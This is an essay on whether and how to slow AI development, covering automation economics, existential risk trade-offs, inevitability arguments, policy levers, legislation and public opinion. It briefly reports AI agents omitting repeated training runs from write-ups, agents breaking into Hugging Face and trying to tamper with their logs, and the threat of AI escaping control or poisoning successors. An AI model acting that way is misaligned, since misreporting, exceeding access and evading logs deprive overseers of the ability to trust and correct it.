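Automating AI research differs from automating chemistry because a system that finds a better training method can use it to build a more capable successor. Any loss of control could therefore carry over from one generation to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors. People who no longer did the research would have fewer chances to notice the problem and might gradually lose the expertise to fix it.

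Faster progress is harder to check. If the software feedback loop made progress ten times as fast, about two and a half years of progress at the current pace would happen during a three-month safety review. Companies also use new models internally before they sell them, so outsiders might not know that the acceleration had begun.

Chan and colleagues also worry that a country or company with a small lead could turn it into a decisive one, and that a rival expecting this might threaten to attack first. A lead in catalysts seems unlikely to have either effect.

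Chemistry and biology have their own dangers, since a machine that designs medicines might also design poisons or viruses. And automated AI research could make AI safer if enough of it went into safety. But the fields differ, which suggests slowing them by different amounts. Chan and colleagues propose that policymakers consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given time. Chemists could meanwhile keep using existing AI, though patients would still be worse off if the best treatments depended on AI not yet built.

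### Automating too fast for workers

Firms may automate too quickly even if AI poses no risk of extinction. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, trace the problem to displaced workers who can't borrow enough. These workers lose income at once but expect to recover some of it when they find a new occupation, so they would like to borrow against that future income.

Suppose a displaced worker earns $30,000 this year and expects $60,000 next year. With logarithmic utility, losing $1,000 now hurts about twice as much as gaining $1,000 next year helps. An investment that costs the worker $1,000 now and produces $1,500 next year would leave them worse off even if they received all of the $1,500. A firm that compares the two sums at an ordinary interest rate would consider it an excellent investment. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that, because the market gets the timing wrong, a government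 should slow automation temporarily even if it doesn't care about inequality.

They measure speed by the half-life, which is the time automation takes to get halfway to its long-run level. Their published figures are much smaller than those in the working paper, in which Beraja and Zorzi (2022) used different values for the model's inputs:

| | 2022 working paper | 2024 published paper |
|---|---|---|
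| Half-life without regulation | 20 years | 16 years |
| Best half-life | 47 years | 22 years |
| Gain in welfare, as a share of consumption | 3.8 percent | 0.20 percent |

Huxiu's *Anthropic的AI效率失灵之忧* (2026), a Chinese commentary, still uses the older figures to support Anthropic's statement that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. The published paper supports a much milder policy, a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 6.5 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

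The total gain of 0.20 percent also combines gains for some people with losses for others. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, other workers lose 0.19 percent and people who start work later lose 0.08 percent. Helping the displaced workers as much with payments instead of the tax would cost about $19,000 each. Beraja and Zorzi put the total cost at about $1.1 trillion, far more than the United States spends on its programme for workers displaced by trade.

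The gains from slowing automation are larger when people have less saved. In the working paper, the gains fell from 3.8 to 0.6 percent when households had more money they could easily spend. So the argument for slowing is probably stronger for drivers and call-centre staff than for well-paid programmers. Beraja and Zorzi also find larger gains when wages in automated jobs fall behind faster than they did after 1980, as might happen with AI.

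But the model assumes that displaced workers can move to occupations that machines haven't taken over. Under full automation there would be no such occupations, so slowing down would give workers more years of wages without solving the problem.

### The case against waiting

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Some writers say that everyone will die if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). People alive today will all die eventually without much better medicine.

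If only life expectancy mattered, a 97 percent risk of immediate death would break even on Bostrom's figures, because survivors would have 1,400 remaining years instead of 40. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the break-even risk falls to about 44 percent. Jones's limit is lower, at 29 percent, mainly because he assumes that lives only double in length. Bostrom doesn't endorse the perspective of existing people as the whole of ethics, but calls it one possible component of a more plausible view.

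All these limits compare taking the gamble with refusing it for good, but to decide on a pace, we need to compare going ahead now with going ahead later. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk is still falling, and that his limits apply once it can't fall any further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, by Tom Houlden, extends Jones's model to allow pauses. Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025 and found that some pause is best in certain cases.

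The earlier illustration can show how much a year's wait has to achieve. Keep the tenfold rise in consumption and the risk aversion of 2, start with a 5 percent risk of extinction, and let each future year count for 2 percent less than the one before, half of that for the chance of dying in the meantime. A successful future is then worth 6.9/0.02, or 345. Waiting is better if

6 + 0.98 × (0.95 + d) × 345 > 0.95 × 345

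where d is the amount by which a year of waiting lowers the risk. The answer is a d of about 0.16 percentage points. If success would also halve the death rate, a year's wait has to lower the risk by about 0.6 points.

Someone who expects medicine to nearly abolish death, and who doesn't discount the future, would require a reduction roughly equal to their own chance of dying during the wait. That reduction is about 0.7 percentage points for the average person worldwide, much larger for someone old or very ill, and much smaller for a healthy child. People of different ages or health could therefore agree on every fact and still want different speeds.

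These thresholds are low, but waiting doesn't automatically reduce risk. If safety researchers can learn what they need only from very advanced models, they may learn little from a pause before those models exist. Companies could also buy more chips during the pause and advance more abruptly when it ended. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. This would let people study the system they were worried about. But that is also when they would be most tempted to skip the pause, and when a system that had already escaped control would do the most damage.

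Waiting can increase the risk when a less careful rival is close behind. Suppose a careful company could launch today with a 5 percent risk, or wait two years and lower it to 3 percent. If a careless rival would launch in one year with a 10 percent risk, waiting two years would double the risk to 10 percent. The careful company could still use most of its one-year lead to make its launch safer. A longer delay would help only if the rival slowed down too, which depends on whether anyone can enforce an agreement.

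### What each side would need to show

People who want to slow down would need to show that the safety gained from each year of waiting outweighs the harm done by the delay. A high risk today doesn't justify waiting by itself, because the risk might be just as high in five years. They would also need to aim the slowdown at dangerous work, such as AI research that runs with little human supervision, and let medical research continue. If the goal is to protect workers, they would need evidence that people displaced by AI can't get through the transition on savings or loans, and that slower automation helps them more cheaply than direct payments.

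People who oppose slowing down would need to show that the risk is already below the limit they accept, or that waiting wouldn't reduce it. Listing the benefits of AI isn't enough if those benefits would arrive safely a few years later. If they argue that delay would cause deaths, they also need to show that faster AI research would bring cures sooner, and that the time saved wouldn't be lost waiting for trials. If they argue from competition, they need evidence about how close the rivals are, because a company with a long lead has time to wait.

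AI companies could start measuring what delaying a release achieves. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after shelving GPT-6.1. It could publish how both models did on the same alignment tests and how much of the improvement came from work done during the delay.

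## Whether a society can choose

A decision about pace matters only if somebody can carry it out. The founders of Mechanize doubt that anyone can. In their October 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley: barriers may delay the water, but it will reach the valley floor. Their argument has four premises:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so societies discover technologies in a more or less fixed order.
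2. Once the groundwork exists, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people make it independently.
3. Bans fail when a technology offers a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute.
4. Machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them.

If all four are true, full automation will come whatever any company or country decides, and people can choose only whether to hasten it.

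### The order of inventions

One technology has to come before another only if the second depends on it, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Five inventions that share the same groundwork and don't need each other could arrive in 120 different orders. Luke Drago, whose company Workshop Labs is developing AI models that each serve one person, makes a similar point in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize. He writes that defences against hacking need not come after new methods of attack.

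Drago also disputes one of Mechanize's examples. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently, and compare the Aztecs with the Spanish. The Aztecs knew about the wheel, but they put it on children's toys, not carts. Historians often blame a lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Maya had built paved roads, one more than sixty miles long.

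The Spanish eventually brought wheeled transport to Mexico. Drago objects that nobody could refute a claim that all useful technology spreads in the end, because the claim has no deadline. That is fair, but the example also supports Mechanize's argument. The Aztecs could ignore the cart for so long partly because none of their rivals used it, and few countries today are that isolated.

Mechanize's evidence for independent invention is stronger. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of a nearly identical design. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had telephones. An engineer who refuses to work on automation should therefore not expect the refusal alone to prevent it.

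But Hall and Héroult were both looking for cheap aluminium. Their story shows that people who want the same thing often find the same method, not that every society will want the same things. A list of simultaneous inventions also can't include feasible technologies that nobody built.

### Which bans have held

According to Barnett and colleagues, countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also generate electricity. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts. Two weaker bans also failed. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century, and US restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

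Nuclear weapons support the argument only in part. No treaty stopped the bomb from being built, but only nine countries have it, and rich industrial countries such as Germany and Japan do not. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from plants that inspectors can look for, whereas anyone can copy encryption software. AI resembles nuclear weapons in that training a leading model takes a large data centre, but once a developer publishes the finished model, it can spread as encryption software did. A ban would therefore have to take effect before training.

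Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They reply that a clone would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. This is reasonable, but it limits their argument to technologies with quick and decisive benefits. Drago calls even this narrower claim unfalsifiable, because he thinks Mechanize infers how useful a technology was from whether people developed it. That goes too far, because people could have predicted in advance that atomic bombs would matter more in a war than human cloning. Neither Drago nor Mechanize attempts a proper test, which would rate many technologies by their expected advantage before checking which bans held.

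Full automation may not pass the test of a quick advantage, even though AI as a whole probably does. A country that refused all AI would fall behind, but one that reserved a few tasks for people might hardly notice the difference for a long time. If those tasks made up 1 percent of today's costs and machines did everything else without limit, output could still reach 7 times today's level by the weak-link formula at a sigma of 0.3, or 100 times at 0.5. A rival that reserved nothing could eventually exceed that ceiling. So the pressure to automate most tasks is strong, but it is much weaker for the last few until both countries are far richer.

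### Replacing workers or assisting them

Barnett and colleagues compare a cleaner who has a better vacuum with a robot that cleans rooms alone, to show why replacing workers beats giving them better tools. The cleaner can be in only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. The argument is convincing once the robot cleans as well as a person and costs less.

Drago thinks tools that assist workers could still compete, because people threatened by automation will pay for anything that keeps them in work. He expects the large number of individual customers to help developers improve such tools quickly, much as growing sales made solar panels cheaper. But he thinks the opportunity could disappear, since people who have lost their wages can't buy much.

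One weakness of the comparison with solar power is that an employer who chooses an assisting tool still has to pay a wage, while people who buy electricity don't care whether it came from coal or sunlight. Suppose a machine alone does work worth $100 an hour, a worker costs $30 an hour, and the tool costs as much as the machine. The worker and the tool together then have to produce more than $130 an hour for the employer to come out ahead. In late 2025, Drago could say that tools that assist people were more useful than agents. Agents have since taken over most of the engineering in AI research projects, so a worker now adds less in those projects.

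Countries where labour has more power make different choices about automation and still have globally competitive businesses, although companies often say that they must automate to remain competitive. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans calls this a compelling case against inevitability. The evidence comes from economies where machines could do only some of the work, so it is more relevant to the next decade than to the automation of the last remaining tasks.

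Whether developers build tools that assist people also depends on what researchers work on. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much AI research aims to replace people. They blame economic incentives and the culture of computer science, where researchers usually judge a system by its final output. They propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties while they work, so that a person can intervene partway through. They also want faster agents, because people cannot work interactively with an agent that takes 20 minutes to answer each question.

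White-box agents would have to learn from records of how people work as well as from what they produce. Programmers have left such records in public code repositories, but lawyers and doctors have mostly left none. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents produce finished programs that no one can read. Programmers in that world could not correct or extend the agents' work, so the agents would replace them.

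Visible steps would help with a problem Epoch AI found in its tests, where agents left repeated training runs out of their write-ups, but they are less likely to save jobs. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting records of their employees' work to automate it. In software, the field with the best records, AI has also taken over an unusually large share of the work.

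### Whether anyone can identify pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues blame the neglect of AI that works alongside people on poor incentives, path dependence and "a pervasive pro-automation ideology". Governments act against fossil fuels because their price leaves out the cost of pollution, but the economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, sees no equally clear market failure behind this neglect. Beraja and Zorzi do identify a market failure, since displaced workers can't borrow enough, but it justifies slowing automation for some years, not changing its long-run outcome.

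Even a government that wanted to help workers might not know which tools to support. Cash machines took over some of bank tellers' work but led banks to open more branches, which helped teller employment. The iPhone was not designed to replace tellers, yet mobile banking reduced the need for branches and teller jobs fell. Tadepalli (2026) uses these examples in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* to argue that a tool's effect on workers depends on the economy and not on the tool. Acemoglu and colleagues praise a search tool that saves patent examiners hours of work, but they accept that the patent office could respond by hiring fewer examiners.

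Tadepalli would rather focus on sharing the gains. This may be right about income, but it leaves out who makes the decisions. An examiner who uses the search tool still decides whether to grant the patent, no matter how many examiners the office employs.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz take a middle position in *steering technological progress*. They find that governments have more reason to steer technology towards helping workers when safety nets work badly. As labour loses value, steering first becomes more desirable, but it eventually loses its effect and governments should rely more on redistribution. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's article on this work, *steering ai to enhance jobs and prepare for future transformation*, presents it as a challenge to "technological fatalism". But if machines could do every task, the economy would presumably be well past the point where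 steering loses its effect, so steering is mainly a policy for the transition.

### Inevitable does not mean desirable

Something can be inevitable without being desirable. An earthquake may be inevitable in a city built on a fault, but the people there still strengthen their houses against it. Barnett and colleagues accept that desirability needs a separate argument, and they give one in their essay. Drago complains that believing in inevitability still makes people feel blameless. He calls this belief technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved.

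Drago also finds it odd that a company would recruit people to bring about something inevitable. Recruiting is consistent with inevitability because Mechanize says that people can change the date. But if a new employee can affect only the date, the only good reason to join is that sooner is better, and inevitability doesn't make that reason any stronger.

Drago quotes Barnett's own earlier estimate of a 1 in 3 chance that wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Barnett expects most people to live well on other income. Someone who accepts both his estimate and his determinism could still want a delay, so that this other income is in place before wages crash.

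### Who would do the choosing

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects questions about AI that Daron Acemoglu posted on social media in October 2026, along with Gans's answers. Neither man treats the direction of AI as fixed. Gans points out that a person always chooses a model's training objective, so the preferences of staff at AI companies affect everyone who uses their products.

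Acemoglu and Gans disagree about how to control AI. By Gans's account, Acemoglu wants "walls on use", which would keep AI in safe domains and treat it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that walls would discourage experiments and leave the rest to a few organisations, and that most people would never have used AI if the industry had started that way. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with badly behaved people.

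Gans's approach is much better suited to mistakes that people can notice and reverse, such as a bad tutoring program, than to an AI that copies itself out of its developer's control. Confining an AI is also easier in some fields than in others. For example, an AI that runs a chemical plant is easier to confine than one that answers everybody's questions.

Acemoglu argues that if AI will change every part of life, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide". He rejects the idea that the subject is too important or complex for anyone but experts. Voters can decide whether a machine may sentence a prisoner without understanding how a model works, but they would need more help to decide how many chips an automated experiment may use.

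### What each lever can change

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for AI and work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, judge eleven policies partly by how well they would hold up across different scenarios. Mechanize's argument adds another test, which is whether a policy can change the final state or only when it arrives.

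| Lever | What it can change | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Which technologies come first | Companies can spend their own money on replacing workers |
| Taxes on automation | Mostly the date | Machines keep getting cheaper |
| Liability for harm | The date, in risky work | Machines may become safer than people |
| Rules that require a human decision | The final state, within one country | The person may approve everything |
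| Limits on automated AI research | The date of whatever needs better AI | Companies can do the research secretly or abroad |
| Treaties | The final state, if every capable country keeps to them | Cheating is hard to detect |

Taxes do little to delay automation when technology improves quickly. If a machine's cost falls by 10 percent a year relative to wages, a 10 percent tax adds about 11 months to the time it takes for the machine to become cheaper than a worker. A tax that doubled the machine's price would add less than seven years.

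Liability could eventually favour automation. A hospital that has to pay for a surgical robot's mistakes will wait to use it until it is reliable. After that, patients might sue a hospital for letting a less reliable human operate.

A rule that requires a human decision can last, because it doesn't depend on people being better at the task than machines. Such a rule works best where customers can't go elsewhere. A country can insist on human judges indefinitely, since its citizens can't take their cases to a cheaper foreign court, but it can't protect its graphic designers in the same way. Whoever makes the decision also needs enough time for it. A reviewer who has to approve 200 machine-written decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

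Funding can change the order of inventions, and sometimes the order affects the result. Drago's best example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete. Funding for white-box agents might make it normal for people to supervise machines before firms have organised their work to run without human supervision. But a company that later found supervision too expensive could still drop it, unless a law prevented that.

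### An American bill and a British proposal

In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that is the most ambitious current attempt to change the final state. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Breaking the law could bring up to 20 years in prison, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill.

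The ban is much broader than its name suggests because it covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A machine that could do everything a person does at a computer would be illegal, even if it were no cleverer than an ordinary employee. But the definition might not cover a thousand specialised machines that each did one job, so the country could still automate a great deal of work.

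The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, Reason, November 2026). That ban would target the software feedback loop but not restrict other automation.

Britain's proposal is less strict but involves more countries. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). *Britain prioritises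 international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a British AI law.

So far the Compact is only a proposal. As described, it would allow machines to do every task as long as people stayed in control of them. It might therefore satisfy someone who mainly fears losing control, but it would not satisfy someone who wants people to keep their jobs.

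### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64 percent of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent think AI is developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

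Voters have acted on some of these concerns. In November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). But their reasons also included electricity bills and water use, and a company rejected by one town can often build in another.

These results show support for a slower pace, but people who think AI is moving too fast may still want machines to do all the work one day. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Governments whose citizens are excited about AI have less reason to sign a treaty that slows it down.

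### Automating some fields and not others

A society could automate medicine and materials research while restricting research on AI itself. *Keep The Future Human*, which calls for limits on computing power to prevent superintelligence, predicts that "Tool AI" will provide almost everything people want from AI. Drago similarly hopes for narrow superhuman tools like AlphaFold.

This would probably mean fewer or later cures. AlphaFold did not speed up drug design much, and the more general AI in Amodei's forecast might well be illegal under Sanders and Casar's definition.

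It is also hard to separate AI research from other fields, because a general model that can analyse tissue data can usually write training code too. Limiting a model's abilities in AI research may not be enough, since Claude Fable 5 did well in the training speedruns despite such a limit.

Some projects belong to both fields. Training a model to predict how a drug will behave is both medical research and AI research, and a method that helps the model learn from less data might also improve a language model. Materials research can lead to better chips, which run more automated researchers. Links like these drive the explosion in the network model by Davidson and colleagues.

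Regulators could set limits by computing power instead of by subject. A hospital's agents could train small models freely, while a company would need permission for automated experiments that used more than a certain number of chips. Whether this would work depends on how large useful experiments have to be. If they need nearly as much computing power as the leading models, inspectors can find them by looking for big data centres, but the shortage of chips would already be slowing the software feedback loop. If small experiments are enough, the limit matters most but is hardest to enforce. Epoch AI allowed each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method, which 24 chips can supply in just over five days. Finding work on that scale inside a large company would mean reading the agents' logs, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with theirs.
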